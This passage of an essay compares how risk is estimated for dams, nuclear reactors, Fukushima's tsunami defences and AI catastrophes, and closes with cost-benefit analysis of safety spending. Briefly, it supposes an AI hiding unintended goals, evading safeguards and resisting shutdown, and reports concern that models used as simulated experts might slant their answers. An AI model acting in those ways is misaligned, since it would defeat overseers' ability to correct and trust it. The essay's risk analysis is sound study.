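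The storm catalogue is patchy too. One of its most important entries, 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in 1942, was measured with a mason jar. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend heavily on specialists' judgment of how far from Smethport that storm could have occurred.

A National Academies committee proposed redefining probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with an extremely low yearly probability of being exceeded in a specified climate period. It left the choice of probability to federal and state agencies. The committee roughly estimated that existing values correspond to yearly probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams. If the probability were 1 in 10,000 at every one, about two would face catastrophic failure each year, which the committee thought society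 would probably not accept. At 1 in 10 million, there would be one such failure in about 600 years. A figure such as the 1 in 10,000 in Reclamation's guideline can therefore seem strict for a single dam yet allow frequent failures across the country.

Historical rainfall records cover 10 to 100 years, far too short a period to measure either probability. The committee therefore wants climate models detailed enough to reproduce individual storms. Researchers would run them many times and count how often extreme rain occurs in the simulated years. The committee expects this to become practical within a decade and recommends a separate project to test whether the models are good enough. Under U.S. law (15 U.S.C. § 8562), NOAA must plan for new estimates within six years of the report and at least every ten years after that.

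Even a good estimate of the probability of extreme rain isn't enough to estimate the probability that a dam fails. According to the National Academies, failures from floods beyond the design criteria are "exceedingly rare" among high-hazard structures. Dams also fail when water erodes a path through the embankment, the foundation gives way, or a gate jams during a moderate flood, and the odds of any of these can't be calculated from rainfall statistics.

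Failures can also come in clusters. *Expert Panel Recommends Major Update for Key Rainfall Metric* reports that more than 50 dams burst in South Carolina in 2015 after over 41 cm of rain fell in six hours. This counts as more than 50 failures in estimating how often dams fail, but as one event in estimating how often such a storm occurs.

### How a reactor risk assessment works

Reactor engineers calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of a plant's parts, because they have no long record of small meltdowns to extrapolate from. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published the first comprehensive assessment of this kind in 1975. The steps below follow one accident path at an imaginary plant.

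1. The analyst picks an initiating event, meaning a disturbance that the plant has to survive. Suppose the plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years on average, a frequency of 0.05 a year.
2. The analyst draws an event tree, which branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Here the first branch is whether either of two diesel generators starts. If neither does, the next is whether a steam-driven pump cools the core until power returns. The path on which everything fails ends in core damage.
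3. For each branch, the analyst draws a fault tree, which traces the failure of a system back to its components. One generator may fail to start because of its fuel pump, its battery or a breaker, with a combined chance of 1 in 100. If the two generators fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But one shared cause, such as a flooded basement, could disable both, and the analyst puts its chance at 1 in 1,000. Together that makes 11 in 10,000.
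4. The analyst multiplies along the path. If the steam-driven pump fails 1 time in 50, the result is 0.05 × 0.0011 × 0.02, or about 1.1 in a million a year.

A full assessment repeats this for thousands of paths, including fires and earthquakes, and adds up their frequencies to get the core-damage frequency. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives 3.8 in 100,000 per reactor-year as an example of how this is typically expressed, or one core-damage accident in about 26,000 years of operation. Further stages estimate how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm.

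The shared cause accounts for ten-elevenths of the risk on the imaginary path, so an analyst who left it out would get 1 in 10 million instead of about 1 in a million. Early assessments made this mistake. In 1966 General Electric put the yearly chance of a catastrophic failure at one of its reactors at one in a million. It assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years, then multiplied 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 as if the failures were independent. The physicist Suvrat Raju (2014) cites this example in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, which attacks the whole method.

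### Predicted and observed core damage

Raju counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors up to the end of 2012. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France, three at Fukushima, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany. By then the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, so there had been one accident per 1,906 reactor-years. The manufacturer Areva had put the core-damage frequency of its new design, the EPR, at 7.08 in 10 million per reactor-year, or one accident per 1.4 million reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is 0.01.

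Raju then calculated the probability that the true accident rate is as low as Areva's figure. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of n accidents in T reactor-years is given by the Poisson formula, (λT)^n × e^(−λT) / n!. With no initial preference for any value of λ, Raju found a probability of about 5 in 10^24. This rose to about 3 in 10^16 when Raju allowed for reactors becoming steadily safer, by up to a factor of 50. The probability was also negligible when Raju counted the three Fukushima accidents as one.

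These tiny probabilities neither refute nor support Areva's figure for the EPR, because the record consists of older reactors and the EPR is a new design. Raju also capped the improvement at a factor of 50, which ruled out in advance the possibility that a new design is a thousand times safer than the first ones. The calculation does show that the average reactor in the record was far less safe than a risk of one in 1.4 million would imply.

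It is fairer to compare the record with risk assessments of operating plants. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) collected recent estimates for 61 US reactors. These ranged from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year, with an average of about 1 in 20,000. The worldwide accident rate is about ten times that average. The US record is one accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. This fits the US estimates reasonably well, since a true rate of 1 in 20,000 would give a 17% chance of at least one accident in that time. But it also fits much higher rates, and from the US record alone Siu and colleagues get a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 a year.

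Siu and colleagues wrote their report for the NRC, which relies on these risk assessments, after critics attacked the assessments following Fukushima. Siu and colleagues object to the worldwide figure mainly because it treats all reactors as interchangeable. The record of a Soviet reactor in the 1980s is of little use for estimating the risk at an American plant today. Even among US boiling-water reactors, the highest estimate is about twenty times the lowest. Owners have also changed their plants, sometimes because a risk assessment exposed a weakness.

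Published versions of the worldwide figure also vary, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, depending on whether researchers include experimental reactors, which designs they pool and whether they count Fukushima as one accident or three. However, Rose and Sweeting, who estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, found little or no sign, depending on the database, that the industry had learned from its accidents. If they are right, the older record is more relevant than the NRC's staff acknowledge.

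Neither side has a precise figure. Siu and colleagues report that the upper end of a plant's estimated range is typically at least ten times the lower end. Those ranges usually leave out errors in the model itself and accidents that nobody thought of, and past estimates have had such gaps. Analysts modeled fires in detail only after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. They paid little attention to reactors shut down for maintenance until a French study around 1990 found that the risk could be comparable to that at full power.

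Risk assessments are more reliable for comparing a plant's risk before and after a change than for estimating its total risk, because many of the errors affect both figures and cancel out in the comparison. An owner can therefore use a model to judge whether a third generator would help, even if the model's estimate of the total risk is wrong.

### The tsunami estimates for Fukushima

The worst error at the Fukushima Daiichi plant was in estimating hazards from outside the plant. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran it, had several estimates of how high a tsunami could be.

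| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tsunami from the 1960 earthquake in Chile, as measured nearby | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Guideline of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | about 6 m |
| 2008 | Reconstruction of the tsunami of 869 | up to 9.2 m |
| 2008 | The earthquake of 1896, moved south to the sea off Fukushima | 15.7 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | about 13 m |

Most of the reactors at Fukushima stood 10 m above the sea. *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards* explains that Japanese guidance told engineers to use the largest tsunami on reliable record or the largest that scientists then thought possible, whichever was higher. The result therefore depended on which earthquakes the experts thought possible. The engineers' society divided the sea off eastern Japan into eight segments and set a maximum earthquake for each based on that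 segment's history. For Fukushima, TEPCO used a magnitude of about 7.5. In July 2002 a government research body had warned that a magnitude 8 earthquake, which releases more than five times as much energy, could happen anywhere along the offshore trench.

TEPCO also reports, in *The scale of the tsunami far exceeded all previously held expectations* (2012), that a trial calculation in 2006 estimated that a tsunami over 10 m would occur once in 100,000 to 1 million years. If that estimate had been right, the chance of one within five years would have been at most 1 in 20,000, but one occurred in 2011. TEPCO says it was testing a method still under development and never took the figure literally.

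Hot Air's *Japanese company knew tsunami could wreck nuke plant -- and did nothing* (2011), a blog post reproducing a Reuters report, describes a TEPCO paper presented in 2007 that gave more reason for concern. On the paper's most conservative assumptions, a tsunami had roughly a 10% chance of testing or overrunning the plant's defences within 50 years, or about 1 in 475 a year. This is consistent with the 2006 figure because the defences were much lower than 10 m. The Japan Times (2012) reports that members of a study group had recognised in August 2006 that a 14-metre tsunami could knock out the plant's power equipment.

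On 11 March 2011, the earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and the tsunami then disabled 12 of its 13 diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each generator had a 1-in-10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 1 in 100 billion. The failures were not independent, because most of the generators were in basements, where one wave could disable them together.

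TEPCO maintains that nobody could have foreseen the magnitude 9 earthquake, in which several stretches of the trench broke together. In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) counter that standard practice was to assume the largest known earthquake could happen anywhere along the coast, and that TEPCO should have planned for a magnitude of at least 8.2.

They also criticise how TEPCO interpreted the geological evidence. TEPCO had looked for sediment from the tsunami of 869 and found some about 4 m above the sea in the north of Fukushima prefecture, but none in the south. Since this didn't match the calculated 9.2 m, the company decided more research was needed. But a seismologist on the investigation committee pointed out that a high cliff had stood on the site of the plant, so a big tsunami would have left no record of damage there. TEPCO had cut that ground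 down from 30 m to 10 m to build the reactors.

The best evidence for Synolakis and Kânoğlu's view is the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met waves of about the same height. In 1968 its planners judged that the likely maximum tsunami was only about 3 m. They also knew of the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, though not how high the water had reached at the site, and they chose to build at 14.8 m. Onagawa's reactors shut down safely. Its planners had no better probability estimate than TEPCO, but they left a large margin because they didn't trust the estimate they had.

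### What a record without accidents proves

A long run without disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If an event has a constant yearly rate λ, the chance of seeing none in N years is e^(−λN), which equals 5% when λN = 3.0. So N years without an event give 95% confidence that the yearly rate is below about 3/N. A dike that has held for 100 years could still have a yearly failure rate of 3%. It takes about 30,000 event-free years to show from experience alone that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and it would take more than 4 million reactor-years to confirm Areva's figure for the EPR.

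Pooling the records of many dams makes such numbers easier to estimate. The 16,000 high-hazard dams in the United States accumulate 32,000 dam-years every two years. If dams failed independently, two years without a failure would suggest that their average failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year. But one storm can hit dozens of dams, so two years without a failure may only mean that no such storm came. Even if the average rate is low, individual dams can still be dangerous.

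Assumptions can also make a record with no events look more informative than it is. US reactors had no large early release of radioactive material in 3,840 reactor-years. By the 3/N rule, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,280 per reactor-year. Siu and colleagues put the upper end of their range at 1 in 10,000, about eight times lower, because of what their method assumes about the rate before it uses any data. They warn that such estimates are especially uncertain when no event has occurred yet.

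### Evidence from smaller events

The probabilities of established hazards are therefore only partly known. At the probability levels that protection standards use, estimates for a dike, a dam or a reactor can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, yet governments still spend heavily on protection. So an uncertain probability is not enough to rule out comparable spending on AI. But engineers do have lesser events that they can use to check and correct their estimates.

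Reactor pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and pumps are much more alike than power plants are. Siu and colleagues report that the operating record of components broadly agreed with the values in the NRC's risk assessments. For whole safety systems, the record and the assessments were reasonably consistent in four of the five types compared. The NRC also examines incidents that stopped short of an accident and uses its models to estimate how likely each was to lead to core damage.

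Small floods help in the same way at Lowestoft, but not everywhere. Synolakis and Kânoğlu note that engineers can use even a small earthquake to check some of their assumptions about how a site will shake, but can't use a small tsunami to check how much water would come over the wall in a large one.

Physical laws hold for waves of any size, so engineers can use them to estimate what a larger earthquake would do before one happens. TEPCO, for example, calculated a tsunami height of about 6 m for one assumed earthquake and 15.7 m for another. But it couldn't use those laws to determine which earthquake to expect.

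A reactor analyst starts an event tree or fault tree with the plant's drawings and a failure rate for each pump. Analysts can draw these trees for AI as well, but Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that AI developers have no complete blueprint of how their systems work inside.

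## How the chance of an AI catastrophe is estimated

People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have no drawings or failure rates to work from, so they mostly publish judgments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on these estimates. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or something about as bad.) If they are right, a society could agree to pay $10 million per statistical life and still not know what an AI safety programme was worth, because nobody would know how many deaths it would prevent.

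### No past cases and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting past cases, by calculating from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Estimating a probability by counting past cases requires a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the one in question. A car insurer can use drivers in the same city, and a different choice of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. It is harder to choose a reference class for political events. In 2015, no country had ever left the euro, so someone estimating the chance that Greece would leave had to decide whether to count failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents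 that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things in doubt. They accept that AI forecasts differ from other forecasts in degree rather than in kind.

A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some forecasters estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain. Even if that assumption held, it would give a date for such AI, not the chance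 of losing control of it.

The asteroid calculation resembles van Dantzig's for the Dutch coast, but the chances of floods, dam failures and reactor accidents are harder to estimate than those of asteroid impacts, though easier than those of an AI catastrophe. TEPCO's tsunami estimates showed that working with a physical system helps less with estimation than the asteroid example suggests. Still, dike and reactor engineers have records of high waters and pump failures, and nobody has a record of that quality for loss of control over AI.

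### Forecasts that differ a hundredfold

The remaining way to estimate the chance is to rely on people's judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and a good record in predicting events such as elections and wars, tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind. The table gives the tournament's forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

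| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and the AI experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Their written reasons contained a lot of speculation about what a superintelligent system might do and hardly any quantitative models. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to general differences in worldview that had little to do with AI. These opinions predate most of the recent progress in AI, so they are better evidence of how far informed people can disagree than of the risk today.

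The risk from AI would far exceed the Bureau of Reclamation's limit for dams on either the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 (0.38%) or the AI experts' (3%), but the expected number of deaths is eight times higher with the experts' figure. The Bureau's limit for a dam failure that would kill more than 1,000 people is 1 in a million a year. If the risk from AI is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' median comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year and the AI experts' to about 1 in 2,600. To fall below the limit, a forecaster would have to put extinction by 2100 at less than about 1 in 13,000, and some of the superforecasters may have done so.

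### Whether a track record helps

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is little reason to trust their estimates of rare risks, because the usual scoring rules barely penalise people who exaggerate such risks. As an example, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with all values from 0 to 100% equally common. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same except that they never go below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

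The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty for forecasting 1% for an event that never happens is only 0.01², or 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to give the better forecaster a 95% chance of getting the better score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

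Their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so differences in luck between the two sets outweigh the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. The forecasters disagree only on the roughly 1,000 questions where the true probability is below 1%, so a tester could use those alone. Severe exaggeration would show up with fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%.

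So researchers can test whether someone exaggerates the chance of rare events in general. But nobody can show that skill in forecasting earthquakes and coups carries over to AI, and the objection holds on that point. Because the forecasts cannot be scored until 2100, the tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that without new evidence, this may only draw later forecasts towards the published medians. Closer agreement in future tournaments might therefore be very weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

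Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of AI risk are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also encourages higher estimates, since it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters could have reasons to underestimate the risk too, but they leave those aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom.

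### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor's last, political objection is that a government that limits what people may do owes them an explanation. Their example is a ban on publishing AI models for anyone to download, which would burden the people and companies that use them. They think a government can't justify that burden with a probability that the forecaster can't explain.

Forecasters have replied that officials make probability claims whether or not they use numbers. A minister who calls a risk "negligible" has made an estimate, but nobody can tell whether it means one in a hundred or one in a million. Numbers also let readers see when opinion shifts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Narayanan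 and Kapoor largely agree that people can sensibly give probabilities to unique events, but they object to the lack of evidence for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. The Ukraine example doesn't address that objection, because forecasters there could watch the crisis develop from week to week.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the existential risk. A stronger objection, which a reader posted under their essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. But an unknown probability isn't necessarily low, as Fukushima showed, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't equally want policies that would do good if the risk were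 high.

A second reader noted that safety work is hard to leave out of a forecast of AI risk, which is a problem for both sides. An estimate of asteroid risk can ignore anything people might do to deflect the asteroid, so it shows the risk without any protection. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecast of 0.38% may therefore already assume a great deal of safety work, and if it does, it is no argument for doing less. To value a safety programme, an economist needs the probability of catastrophe both with and without it, and the tournament's headline figures include neither.

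Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a frequency or a theory for loss of control, and that a median forecast of 3% doesn't deserve the trust that engineers place in a pump's failure rate. The hundredfold spread in estimates is less decisive than they suggest, because published estimates of reactor risk also differ by large factors and regulators still use risk assessments. Critics of those assessments can dispute specific assumptions, such as those about a particular valve or wave height, whereas a bare forecast of 3% states no assumptions to dispute. Several groups are now trying to build AI estimates that critics can examine in the same way.

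### Splitting the risk into steps

Risk modellers write down a path from something an AI system can do to the harm it might cause, then estimate each part. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe one approach, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, which adapts the probabilistic risk assessment used for reactors. It multiplies three probabilities:

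P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

If an assessor put these three probabilities at 50%, 10% and 2%, their product would be 0.1%. Since such inputs are rough, Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of likelihood instead of exact figures. They combine the band with the severity of the harm, which ranges from marginal to globally catastrophic, to reach one of ten risk levels. The bands avoid false precision, but if the top of a band is ten times the bottom, the amount of spending it justifies also varies by a factor of ten.

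Other modellers use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each box has a probability that depends on the boxes feeding into it. These are useful because the steps of an attack are rarely independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers using AI succeed at each one half the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. But suppose half of AI systems are good at hacking and give attackers a 90% chance at every step, while the other half are poor at it and give them 10%. The average for each step is still 50%, but the whole attack succeeds 30% of the time. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, think success at one step is likely to be linked to success at others, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. They report that most current models assume independence.

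Networks can require many probability estimates. For example, someone has to supply 1,024 separate probabilities for a yes-or-no box with ten yes-or-no boxes feeding into it. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't easily show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

### A ransomware model with its numbers

The most detailed public example is a set of nine cyberattack models by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. One model covers gangs of about ten people who break into smaller companies, copy their files, encrypt the originals and demand money. The researchers first estimated the yearly damage without AI.

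1. They counted the gangs. They assumed about 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger operators, of which about 200 are gangs of the right size. Of these, 40% attack companies of the right size, 40% of those both copy and encrypt files, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 gangs.
2. They estimated how many attacks each gang attempts in a year. The gang's working hours suggested 150, records of successful attacks suggested 350, and a guess at how often a gang needs a payment to stay motivated suggested 400. They settled on 200.
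3. They multiplied the chances of success at each stage. The gang gets in 60% of the time, then runs its software (50%), gains administrator rights (70%), spreads through the network (65%) and does the damage (80%). These five multiply to 11%, and some easier steps reduce the total to 6.4%.
4. They estimated the damage. About 30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000. The total is about $0.8 million.

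The yearly damage is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million. Anyone who doubts the result can say which input they think is wrong. The researchers also gave low and high values for most of the inputs, meant as the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
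| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

With the chance of success held at 6.4%, multiplying the low values gives $1.7 million a year and multiplying the high values gives $2.4 billion. The values are unlikely to be all low or all high, but the gap shows how quickly uncertainty grows when people multiply rough numbers, even for a common crime.

Ransomware attacks are common, so the researchers could at least check their result against actual payments. If every member of a ransomware group earned as much as the members of these ten gangs, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. The recorded total for 2024 was $813 million.

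They then added AI. Nobody has measured how much AI helps such gangs, so the researchers used two sets of test problems: Cybench, with 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. They asked experts what each input would be if a given problem were the hardest one that the gangs' AI could solve. They approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. One expert apparently overlooked the value without AI and gave a figure a third as large.

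Repeating that work for all nine models would have taken too much effort, so for the other eight the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts. They tested this method on the ransomware model, for which they had human answers. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts' answers imply yearly damage of between $9 million and $1.7 billion with the AI of autumn 2025, and between $30 million and $2.9 billion with AI that could solve every test problem. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large.

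AI raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' responses suggested that the AI tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the original estimates, which pulled the averages down, so some of the apparent reduction in damage comes from the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

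This model is also a poor basis for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. It measures harm in dollars, leaves out any improvement in companies' defences, and doesn't model rare extreme outcomes separately. An analyst can't extrapolate from $102 million of ordinary extortion to an attack that kills thousands, because such an attack might have quite different causes.

### Checks that nobody has made

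Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 specialists to discuss what such models still lack. The biggest gap is validation. An insurer can compare a flood model with past floods, but the AI catastrophes modellers want to estimate have never happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Modellers can't wait for enough disasters to test the models, because the models are meant to estimate the risk before those disasters happen.

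Modellers can partly check their estimates. They can vary an input and see whether the result changes much. If it doesn't, an error in that input matters less. They can also run trials in which some novices get AI help with a hacking task and others don't, then compare the difference in their results with the figure in the model. The same safeguard might also reduce the damage most in two models even if their totals differ, a strength that reactor risk assessments share.

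Jackson and colleagues call it circular to use language models as experts on the danger from AI, and they warn that more capable models might recognise the exercise and slant their answers. Human specialists are scarce, though, because the job requires knowledge of both AI and the field under threat.

The workshop also concluded that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only a few of a very large number of scenarios. A regulator can still use a lower bound to show that a system exceeds a risk limit, since adding scenarios can't reduce the total. But a low estimate can't show that the system is safe, as a protection standard requires its owner to do.

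### Why AI companies use capability thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks name capabilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and specify what the company will do once a model has them, which might be to tighten security or delay release. The companies mostly don't set limits on the probability of a catastrophe.

A company can test what its model can do, but to estimate the risk it would also need to know how many people want to misuse the model, how often they would try, how good their targets' defences are and how much damage would follow. The ransomware example shows how rough those numbers are even for a common crime. A reactor operator can calculate a core-damage frequency because the plant has a fixed design and a limited set of safety systems, whereas a general-purpose AI model has users all over the world who put it to uses its developer never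 planned.

The drawback is that a capability can create risk without showing how large that risk is. A similar rule for dams would require extra precautions at every reservoir above a certain volume, regardless of how likely the dam was to fail or whether the precautions made failure less likely. Murray and colleagues make a similar complaint about the companies' frameworks in their methodology paper. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (significant help to an attacker) also leave room for argument about when a model has reached the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues add that the safety practices now emerging for AI often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

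Legislators have not supplied a probability either. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This sets the size of the loss but not its probability, whereas Reclamation's guideline for dams gives a yearly probability for each death toll. The European Union's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. These rules aren't enough to work out how much spending is justified, because that requires multiplying the loss by its probability.

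### Misuse and loss of control

The evidence is much better for some AI catastrophes than for others. Criminals and states already misuse AI, and the companies they attack keep records. Researchers have used more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to identify which parts of a cyberattack it makes easier. Trials can measure how much AI helps beginners. The absence of attacks with biological weapons is also evidence, but it is weak. Twenty years without one would show with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance had been below about 15%, and that record mostly predates capable AI.

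Some of this evidence will get harder to collect. To measure how much AI helps attackers, researchers need to compare attacks made with AI to attacks made without it. Once attackers use AI for everything, researchers will be able to make that comparison only in trials with volunteers.

Loss of control offers no such comparison, because the risk doesn't exist without advanced AI. Cyber modellers can also work from a widely accepted list of the steps in an attack, and Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes loss-of-control scenarios as unprecedented by definition and concludes that early models must rely heavily on expert judgment. It cites the NRC, which also asks experts for estimates, but those estimates fill gaps in a model that contains thousands of measured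 failure rates, whereas nearly every number in a model of loss of control would be a judgment.

That difficulty remains when the problem is split into steps. Suppose two people agree that AI would have to acquire goals its developers didn't intend, hide them, evade its safeguards and resist attempts to shut it down. If one person gives each of these four stages a 50% chance and the other gives each 10%, their overall estimates are about 6% and 0.01%. A fivefold disagreement at each stage becomes a 625-fold disagreement about the result, which is wider than the gap between the quartiles in the 2022 tournament. Splitting the problem does show them where they differ, though, and developers can test for some of the stages, such as whether a model tries to evade its safeguards, before anyone has lost control of a model.

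## Deciding how much to pay when the probability is disputed

A government has to set a budget for AI safety even though forecasters disagree about the risk. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government would average the forecasts, and the disagreement itself would not change how much it should pay.

### Averaging the forecasts

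An official who thinks the two groups equally likely to be right gets an average of 1.69%. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of the risk, however large the risk is. At $10 million per statistical life, it is worth $3,800 to each American if the superforecasters are right and $30,000 if the experts are. The average is $16,900, which is also what the programme would be worth if everyone agreed on 1.69%. (If it cut the risk by a fixed 0.1 percentage points from either starting level, it would be worth $10,000 in both cases, and the dispute wouldn't matter at all.)

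The higher forecast accounts for 89% of the average, which is the basis for the objection that averaging lets the most alarmed forecaster decide. High forecasts can move the average more than low ones because no forecast can go below zero. If the superforecasters lowered their figure to zero, the average would fall only to 1.5%, but if the experts raised theirs to 30%, it would rise to about 15%. Even if an official thinks someone forecasting 50% has only a 1% chance of being right, including that forecast adds half a percentage point to the average, which is more than the superforecasters' whole estimate.

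Climate economists have had the same argument. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) estimated the chance of extreme warming from 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Each gave a temperature that the warming had only a 5% chance of exceeding, and these averaged about 7°C. For one study, which had found no upper limit, Weitzman used another published figure, 8.2°C. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that with the original figure the average would have been infinite. Nordhaus would give a study with 10,000 observations far more weight than one with ten. Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), arguing that most of the studies are different, equally credible models of the climate, not repeated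 samples from one correct model.

AI forecasts seem closer to the case Weitzman describes. No forecaster has more observed catastrophes to draw on than another, so the official can't base the weights on sample sizes. The official can still give less weight to a forecaster who offers no reasons, but has to defend that weight as a judgment.

Another way to combine the two forecasts is to multiply them and take the square root, which gives 1.07%. This reduces the influence of the higher forecast but can give the lowest one too much, since a single forecast of zero makes the result zero whatever the others are.

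### Break-even analysis

An official can also postpone the dispute by asking how much a programme would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost, as the Department of Homeland Security does for terrorism rules. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley provide the numbers for such a calculation for a package of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as any event that kills at least 5 billion people.

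1. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a catastrophe would kill at least 5/9 of them. If Americans face the same risk as everyone else, the package cuts each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points.
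4. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
5. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
6. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year means dividing by 1.07^10, or about 1.97, which leaves $646 billion.

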